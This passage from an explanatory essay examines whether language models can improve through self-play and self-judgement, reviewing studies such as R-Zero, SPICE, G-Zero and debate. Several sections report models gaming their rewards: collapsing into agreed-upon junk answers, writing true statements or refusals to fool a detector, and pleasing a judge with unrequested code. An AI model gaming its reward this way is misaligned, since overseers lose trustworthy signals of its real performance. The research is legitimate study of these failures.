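To test whether computation alone can create structure, the researchers used elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained a language model to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 it made no progress, because the results looked random to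 it. Under rule 54 it kept improving during training, and the data had high epiplexity.

The three rules are equally short and no data came from outside the computer, but the model still had plenty to learn from Rule 54. Finzi and colleagues suggest that, in a related experiment, models without enough computing power to follow the rule step by step had to learn about larger patterns instead, such as shapes that travel along the row and collide.

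Another experiment used records of chess games written in two orders, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Both contain the same total information, but working out the board from the moves is much easier than working out the moves from the board. The harder, board-first order had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee such a benefit, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to the task.

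This is a good answer to the data processing argument in the case of Go, where computation can substitute for data. It also applies to a language model that has never derived most of what its training text implies.

### Facts that nothing in the model implies

The reply doesn't cover facts that a model's information leaves undetermined. If someone tosses a coin inside a sealed box, a model should give heads a probability of 50%, however long it thinks. Whether the chemist on the high street will retire next year may be another such fact. If everything the model has read fits both answers equally well, further calculation gives it no reason to favour either.

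Epiplexity also does not measure truth. The patterns that rule 54 produces have plenty of structure but contain no information about shops. Training on an elaborate simulation of a flat earth could teach a model a lot of structure while making its picture of the real earth less accurate.

Many practical questions fall in between. By connecting clues from separate texts, such as the chemist's age and an advertisement for his lease, a model might raise its probability that he will retire from 50% to 90%, but it can't justify going higher than the clues support. The inequality limits how much a learner can infer from its data, and computation determines how close it gets to that limit. Neither theory shows how much a given language model can still improve this way, so the rest of the argument depends on experiments.

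### Training on generated text

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on text written by the one before. The models got worse each time, an effect the researchers called model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear first.

Sampling alone can remove rare facts from the training data. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain village, and the next training set consists of a thousand documents written by the current model. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the village (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, the next model learns nothing about the village and can't pass anything on to later models. Common subjects remain, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Real models also introduce errors.

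Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage. Shumailov's team found that the models declined far less when a tenth of the original text stayed in each training set. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. They proved that for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to noisy data, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the error after ten rounds is ten times that of the first. When the new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first round.

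Model collapse is therefore weaker evidence against self-play than it may seem. It happens when unselected model output replaces human text. The self-play methods tested on code and proofs start from a model already trained on human text, and most use a verifier to select what to train on. But keeping the original data only protects what a model has already learned, and adding machine-written summaries of that data provides no new information about the world.

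### Sharpening and pass@k

Even with a verifier, training may only sharpen a model, so that it gives its best existing answers more often. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem has probability p of success, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model is given 100 problems. It solves each of 80 problems on 20% of its attempts and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 60 of those 80 on 90% of its attempts, but no longer solves the other 20 of the 80.

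| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 54% |
| 4 | 47% | 60% |
| 16 | 78% | 60% |
| 64 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts, because training made the trained model more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beat their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem. When both had many attempts, the base models caught up and often did better. The researchers concluded that this training mostly drew out abilities the base models already had.

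Other researchers suspected that the training had been too short. Later in 2025, a team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that its base model could not solve no matter how many attempts the team allowed. It improved most on tasks where the base model had been weak.

Both results are hard to interpret because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. A base model can therefore seem to catch up through luck. Conversely, a base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will fail a test of 1,000 attempts 99% of the time. The ability would then look new after training,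 even if training had only made it more common.

The dispute remained open in 2026. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) still listed reliance on memorised knowledge among the ways a model's scores can rise without it learning anything new. That year's mathematical results don't settle the dispute, but they make the distinction less important in practice. Most users would not get a proof that a base model finds once in ten million attempts until training makes it more likely.

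The outcome matters less for knowledge of the world than it might seem, because a model that learns a new way to solve equations has gained a real ability but still hasn't observed anything.

### Why closed loops level off

Liu and colleagues accept that computation can give a model something to learn. They argue that self-play often stops providing new things to learn because the proposer, the solver and any verifier played by the model all use the same weights. Self-play works as long as the proposer uses those weights to produce problems with structure the solver hasn't yet learned. The solver learns nothing new from problems that are too easy and can't distinguish problems that are too hard from noise.

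They measure this with an estimate of epiplexity. A model trains on the self-play data, and the researchers compare how well it predicts each token, or piece of text, before and after:

S ≈ Σ [log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Here Zᵢ is a token, Pᵢ is the model just before it first sees that token, and P_M is the fully trained model. A token that took 5 bits to encode at first and 2 bits after training adds 3 bits to the total. Tokens that the model could already predict, or never learns to predict, add almost nothing. A large model can memorise random text, which would inflate the total, so the researchers use text held out of training to decide when to take the measurement.

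The experiments used Absolute Zero's three types of coding task. In one experiment, solver models of different sizes trained on problems from different proposers. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information, and tasks that involved writing a program from examples contained much more of it than those that involved predicting an input or an output. The amount a solver could learn rose with its size up to a point, then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest models memorised the data instead of learning its structure.

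In the other experiment, the researchers measured how much learnable information the problems contained over many rounds of self-play. The amount fluctuated sharply without rising steadily, whereas a loop that worked like AlphaGo Zero's should have given the solver something further to learn in each round. The solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns.

In *Position* (2026), the slides for their talk, the same researchers argue that this kind of training isn't real self-play, because it isn't a zero-sum game and has no Nash equilibrium to approach. They compare it to a curriculum that the model writes for itself. This difference helps explain why the guarantees that apply to Go don't carry over, and why even a Lean-checked loop like Self-Guided Self-Play levels off.

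Liu and colleagues suggest passing the solver's improvements back to the proposer and verifier, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it seek outside information that suits its current level. Neither experiment tests these remedies. The experiments were small, and the researchers note that few people have validated epiplexity as a measure and that not everything learnable is useful.

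Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, examined the questions in a failing loop, R-Zero, which takes the solver's most common answer as correct. They expected concept drift, in which the model reinforces its own biases until its questions and answers move away from the facts, and diversity collapse, in which the proposer keeps returning to familiar kinds of question.

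The diversity of R-Zero's questions, scored by the variety of their two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of this to length as well, so both measures partly reflected length rather than progress.

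Their own method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human writing to the loop. Before writing a question, the proposer sees between zero and five examples chosen at random from a small set of human-curated questions. The solver trains on both the human-curated and the invented questions, except the easiest and hardest. The human-curated set contained about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table shows average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for two Qwen3 models. The General-Reasoner model trained on the whole WebInstruct collection.

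| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which uses no human questions, produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. Adding human examples raised scores by a further 1.4 to 3.0 points and kept the length and variety of the questions stable. With 5% of the collection, the larger model did about as well as General-Reasoner, while the smaller one was still 3.6 points behind.

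When Yu and colleagues drew the human questions from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field. Developers can therefore influence what a loop teaches by choosing the questions, but the result also suggests that the loop improves the model less in subjects the questions leave out.

### Loops that read outside text

R-Few's examples show the proposer what a good question looks like. Other methods give it documents to ask about, which the solver can't see. The proposer then has information the solver lacks, even though both are the same model.

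In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. A proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches a copy of Wikipedia for related facts. It then writes a question that leads to the answer through several of these facts. A solver must find the answer through its own searches, and the proposer gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails.

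A proposer with this reward could write questions with wrong answers. To prevent this, the solver first tried each question using the proposer's search results, and the system discarded any question the solver got wrong. A proposer that had found five biographies could still pass this check by asking who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible to answer from the whole of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed four irrelevant documents into the search results. Without any check, the model averaged 49.5% on simple questions and 36.7% on questions that need several steps. With the check and the extra documents, it averaged 60.0% and 41.6%.

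The full method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model across seven sets of questions from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2%, because the solver soon learned to answer the kinds of question that a fixed proposer generated. Training only the proposer raised it only to 41.7%. Models already trained for search gained about two points.

These figures show that self-play can make a model better at finding things out, but they aren't a direct test of open loops against closed ones, since the main comparisons don't include a closed loop. People also supplied the proposer's starting answers, which came from public training sets. The model could search Wikipedia during the test, so a higher score doesn't mean it had stored more facts in its weights.

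*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of loop. Its proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without the passage or a search engine. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts at a question, the reward is 1 if the solver gets four right, 0.82 for two, 0.37 for one, and 0.04 for none or all eight.

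The proposer's questions changed during training. An early version of the proposer, given a passage about the solar system, asked for the diameter of the moon. A later version described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star was. The passage supplied the answer to both questions, but the later one also required the solver to reason about relative sizes.

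The researchers compared the method, SPICE, with two loops that use no documents, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. They also trained each model on questions from a much larger model that stayed fixed. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | OctoThinker, 3 billion | OctoThinker, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
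| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Questions from a larger model | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored between 2.2 and 4.2 points higher than the better of the two closed loops. The closed loops gained between 3.5 and 9.4 points over the untrained models, so a closed loop achieved more than half of SPICE's improvement in every case. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that closed loops teach a model nothing, though sharpening could explain part of them.

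The methods differed in how they rewarded the proposer as well as in their use of documents. When the researchers removed the documents from SPICE, the smaller Qwen3 model scored 40.7 instead of 43.9. When they kept the documents but rewarded the proposer by Absolute Zero's formula, which favours harder questions, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. Choosing questions of the right difficulty seems to have mattered at least as much as having outside text.

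Small differences between these scores may also be due to chance. SPICE reports a score of 27.8 for R-Zero on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, while R-Few reports 36.4 for R-Zero on the same benchmark with the same 4-billion-parameter model.

The subjects of the documents affected the results. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning. But the benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge together, so these scores don't show how many new facts the model learned.

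The solver's training also limits which facts it can learn. If it never guesses the moon's diameter, it has no correct attempt to learn from. Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this, because a solver that knows nothing will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time, and training can then make that choice more likely. But such a question conveys at most two bits about the world, far less than the passage itself. Training the model to predict the passage would teach it the facts more directly.

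A loop that reads documents can take in what other people have observed, but this answers the sceptics' objection only for facts that someone has written down. If the documents share an error, the proposer will write questions that reward a model for repeating it. The documents can also be out of date. Search Self-play used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so practice with it could not show a model what happened to a street that closed to cars in 2019.

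## Whether a learner's own judgement can replace the referee

A training loop that reads documents works only if someone has written the answer down. For many open questions, such as whether closing the high street would help its shops, no document contains the answer and no program can check a proposed answer. To train on these questions, the learner or a copy of it has to grade the learner's answers.

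The four views disagree most sharply about whether a learner's own judgement can replace the referee. Researchers who want to extend the loop to whatever a program can check would leave out questions that a program can't check. Silver and Sutton would wait for real-world results, such as sales figures. Those who think a learner can improve its model by thinking need its judgement to be good enough to train on. Sceptics expect a learner that marks its own work to become more confident without becoming better informed.

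To test self-judgement, researchers usually pick problems with known answers, hide the answers during training and use them only to score the result.

### The generation–verification gap

Grading its own work can help a model only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference. They had a model write many answers to each question and grade them, then threw away the ones it had graded poorly. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

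gap(f) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the true average score of model f's answers, and û is the grade the model gives an answer. The function w turns that grade into a weight, typically 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it, and f[w(û)] stands for the answers that remain.

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time. When it grades its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of the answers it keeps are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepted 70% of both kinds, there would be no gain, however carefully it explained its grades.

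Song and colleagues tested whether selecting a model's answers by its own grades improves its results, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. On school mathematics, selection didn't help the smallest models with nearly any method of grading, but it helped the medium and large ones if they reasoned before giving a grade. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models benefited. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selection raised this by 17 percentage points.

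On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model. Checking an answer about who won an election requires the same fact as giving one, so a model that doesn't know the fact can't grade the answer either. This makes it harder for a model to improve its own world model, much of which consists of such facts. A model can still check a fact against its other beliefs, as in deductive closure training, but that helps only if those beliefs are relevant to the fact.

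The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when models trained on the answers they had approved, at about the same rate for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. In a separate test with a fixed judge, the gap was smaller for stronger writers because their mistakes were harder to spot. A learner's progress can therefore make its judge less useful unless the judge also improves.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are probably much better graders. But the trivia result may not depend on model size, since the gap was 0.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points for a 72-billion-parameter one.

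### Majority votes

The simplest way for a model to judge itself is to answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used such votes in a loop where a proposer wrote questions and a solver answered them. The model received only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The solver made four attempts at each question and earned a reward of 1 for each attempt that matched the most common answer and 0 for the others. The proposer earned 1 unless the attempts all agreed or all differed.

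An example from the training shows how a vote can reward an error. The proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If three of the four attempts drop the decimals and one keeps them, the three wrong attempts each receive a reward of 1 and the right one receives 0. Training compares each reward with the average, here 0.75, so it makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The proposer also receives a reward, because the attempts didn't all agree.

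The researchers tested the loop on problems with known answers, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. For programming, the proposer wrote five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward was the share of those tests its code passed.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Self-play | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| Self-play with a fixed proposer | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
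| Self-play that rewards only the right format | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |

The gain in multiplication seems real. In algebra, however, rewarding the solver only for formatting its answer correctly also produced 11 of the 16 points gained. Training lasted only 100 steps, and the table reports the best test score from those steps, so a later decline would not appear in it.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for agreement among its 32 attempts at each human-written problem, then tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

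Training a model on its own majority vote can raise its accuracy without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right and comes up 60% of the time. On the other 30, the right answer comes up 30% of the time and a wrong answer comes up 50% of the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 51%. If training teaches it always to give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% overall but falls from 30% to zero on the 30 difficult questions. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim of a similar method as getting one attempt to do as well as a vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this kind of training pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

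On the third training set, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Agreement among the attempts rose sharply at the same time, because the model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This gets the maximum score from a vote and is easier than solving the problems.

Other experiments ended similarly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a model after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sugar a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because every attempt agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on mathematics by majority vote.

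Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. They could stop training at the right time by testing the model on a few problems with known answers, though this brings back an outside referee. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also helped. So did taking all the votes from the original model before training began, which worked about as well as collecting new votes as the model improved. This differs from AlphaGo Zero, where each improvement in the network gave it better searches to learn from.

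R-Zero, whose questions drifted in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, adds a proposer that is rewarded most when half of the solver's attempts match the most common answer. The vote is least reliable on these questions. When R-Zero's developers used GPT-4o to check the voted answers, the share it judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, and the solver was training on a growing share of wrong answers.

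*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still called it an open question when training without correct answers works. One complication is that some models improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness, and some have already seen the test problems. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes.

### Grades from a model judge

Voting only works on short answers that a program can compare, so it can't rank two essays or two plans. A model can grade such work instead. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, one model plays both sides of a game. It writes requests that are meant to get low scores from a judge, then tries to answer them in ways that score high.

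Jakub Kuba and colleagues, who developed the method in 2025, found that this game could degenerate. With one judge, the model began answering most requests in Python, even when no one had asked for code. They therefore added a quality reward, in which a fixed copy of the original model grades each exchange and both sides receive the grade. This rewards both sides for keeping the exchange sensible, but the game is no longer zero-sum. They report gains in instruction-following, mathematics and coding for a model with 3 billion parameters. The gains in mathematics and coding are easier to trust than better grades for open-ended replies would be, because the answers can be checked independently.

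Adding a second grade doesn't stop a model from finding answers that its judge overrates. The critic in Branwen's daydreaming loop had the same weakness.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe such exploitation in detail in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They wanted to train a detector to spot statements that a document doesn't support. A generator that started from the same model wrote false statements for the detector to practise on. The detector judged each statement ten times, and the generator's reward followed Absolute Zero's formula, so a statement caught twice earned 0.8.

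The generator learned to write true statements. The detector seldom flagged them, so they earned high rewards, and the program then labelled them false and gave them to the detector as training examples. To stop this, the researchers took correct answers from an existing set of questions and rewarded the generator only if its statement left out the correct answer or introduced names that weren't in the document or the question. It then produced refusals and empty remarks, which also left out the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for those.

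With these safeguards, the detector improved on a human-labelled test. But it had also started from human-labelled data or used human labels to select its early training examples. The competition produced harder examples, and information from outside the competition kept their labels accurate.

### Measuring the effect of a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without a judge. A proposer writes a request and a short hint. The generator answers the request without seeing the hint. The program then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator can see it:

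δ = (1/T) Σ [log P(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log P(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

Here q is the request, h is the hint, and a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the original answer. If the hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The generator also writes an answer when given the hint, and it is trained to prefer that answer to its original one.

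The weakness is that δ measures how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. Suppose the learner is asked to explain a fall in sales on a high street, and the hint blames a new supermarket that doesn't exist. The hint could change the answer a great deal, and training would then treat the false explanation as an improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method approaches the best possible policy, but with an error that depends on how often the hinted answer is actually worse. Measuring how often that happens would require a reliable way to judge answers.

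The researchers ran two rounds with two models of 8 billion parameters and compared the results with R-Zero.

| Test | Qwen3 before | R-Zero | G-Zero | Llama 3.1 before | R-Zero | G-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Following instructions | 43.1 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Chat | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 24.1 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
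| Average of seven scores | 34.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 42.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 |

R-Zero improved Qwen's mathematics but made it worse at everything else, and it made Llama worse on every test. G-Zero avoided most of this damage, but its gains were small. The largest was 5.2 points for Qwen on AIME 2025, which is between one and two of the competition's 30 problems. AIME has known answers, and a fixed program checks whether a reply follows instructions, but Llama's largest gain was on the chat test, where a larger language model judged the replies.

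Two rounds are too few to show whether the proposer would eventually learn to exploit δ, but the researchers already had reason to distrust high values. Although the proposer got a higher reward for a larger δ, they trained the generator only on the half of the examples with the smallest δ values. Training on the other half gave a slightly lower average score after one round (34.0 against 35.0), and they suspected that some of the hints in that half gave away the answer.

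### Practice on related problems

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) avoids self-grading in another way. When a model faces a hard programming problem and can't tell whether its solutions are right, the method has it practise on related problems that Python can check. One hard problem involved finding the greatest common divisor of groups of numbers in a list, so the proposer set the easier task of counting how many numbers in a list each divisor divides.

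As in Absolute Zero, the correct outputs come from running a program that the proposer wrote. The solver earns 1 if its own program gives the same outputs on every test. If it succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The model never finds out whether it has solved the original problem.

The researchers chose 28 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sometimes solved, but less than 70% of the time. They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 50 steps, then scored its solutions on about 40 outside tests per problem. The average success rate rose by 35 percentage points, with most of the gain in the first ten steps. The success rate barely rose on the nine problems that the model had originally solved in at most 10% of attempts.

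The same 28 problems also show when voting fails. The researchers grouped 512 of the original model's programs by behaviour, and the largest group was correct for only 10 of the problems. The model had solved each of those 10 in more than 40% of its attempts and each of the other 18 in fewer than 30%. Voting did slightly better than self-play when the correct group was the largest, much worse when it was second, and failed completely when it was third or lower. A loop that rewarded the most common behaviour would therefore have trained the model on a wrong program for most of these problems, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones.

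The result is strong evidence that a model can make progress on a problem without a verifier for that problem. But the model still practised only on problems where Python could check its answers. Problems related to the high street question, such as whether a bus lane would help a different town's shops, have no verifier either.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which the learner's opponent does the checking. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which copy was more truthful and useful. The reward is zero-sum, so the copies can train by self-play.

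The proposal draws on an analogy with Go. A beginner usually can't tell who is ahead halfway through a game, but can count the score if two experts play it to the end. Similarly, a judge who can't follow a complicated argument may be able to settle one small disputed step, and the debaters are supposed to find the step that matters. If one debater claims that a street closure would double the chemist's sales, the other can ask where the new customers would come from, and then dispute a single figure in the reply.

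Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If it holds, an honest debater can always beat a dishonest one under ideal play, so training favours honesty. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that people's biases might make the assumption false.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a program that identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. When two debaters took turns revealing six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was correct 88.9% of the time. The debaters chose their pixels by tree search instead of learning to debate, and they couldn't lie about a pixel's value.

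In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used self-play to train language models to debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy, measured against known answers, by about four percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, produced no such improvement. The opponent therefore seems to help, at least when the debaters can quote from a text that settles the question.

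In some other methods called debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge to persuade. In 2025, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues compared this with a simple vote on seven benchmarks and found that the vote accounted for most of the gain. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of the process, exchanging answers doesn't change the expected accuracy. The copies have no new information, and nothing in the exchange favours true answers over false ones.

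The assumption about lies also has a known weakness. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is false, but has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty step at random. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules that let an honest debater win without finding the flaw, but their proof requires that small errors in the estimated probability of each step don't change the conclusion much.

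If a copy of the debaters replaces the human judge, all three may share a mistake, just as both sides in KataGo's self-play games misjudged rings of stones. Even with an ideal judge, some debates would depend on a fact that neither the judge nor the debaters know, such as how many shoppers arrive by car. The debaters could then only tell the judge what to find out.

### A test on later events

These experiments don't settle whether a model can improve its world model by judging its own answers. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or whether a reply follows instructions, and many of the training runs were short. A better test would train a model for thousands of steps on its own judgement alone, then score its forecasts of events that happen after training ends.

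The model would need to run in a closed loop, without news, a search engine or a code checker. Researchers would save a copy at regular intervals and have each copy forecast, say, 2,000 events, such as election results, prices and the effects of new local policies. They would publish the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so that no one could pick the best copy afterwards.

One suitable measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A loop based on votes would probably score badly. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A model that gives them a probability of 0.7 will average 0.21. If training on votes makes it give its most common verdict with complete confidence, it will average 0.30.

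Some apparent improvements would come only from better-judged confidence. If the model began by giving those events 0.9, its average would be 0.25, and it could reach 0.21 just by becoming less sure of everything. The researchers should therefore adjust the original model's confidence on a separate set of past events before comparing each trained copy with it. They would also need a copy trained for the same time on random rewards, to measure any gain that doesn't depend on judgement. Another copy, trained on the real outcomes of past events, would measure how much a true referee would have added.

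If, over many rounds, the self-judging copies kept getting better at predicting events and improved more than the copy with random rewards, that would be strong evidence that a learner can improve its world model without a referee. A rise followed by a collapse, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, would suggest that the learner had gained only what its first judgements could teach it. The researchers could get a quicker answer by using an older model and past events, but they would have to make sure that its training data contained no reports of those events.
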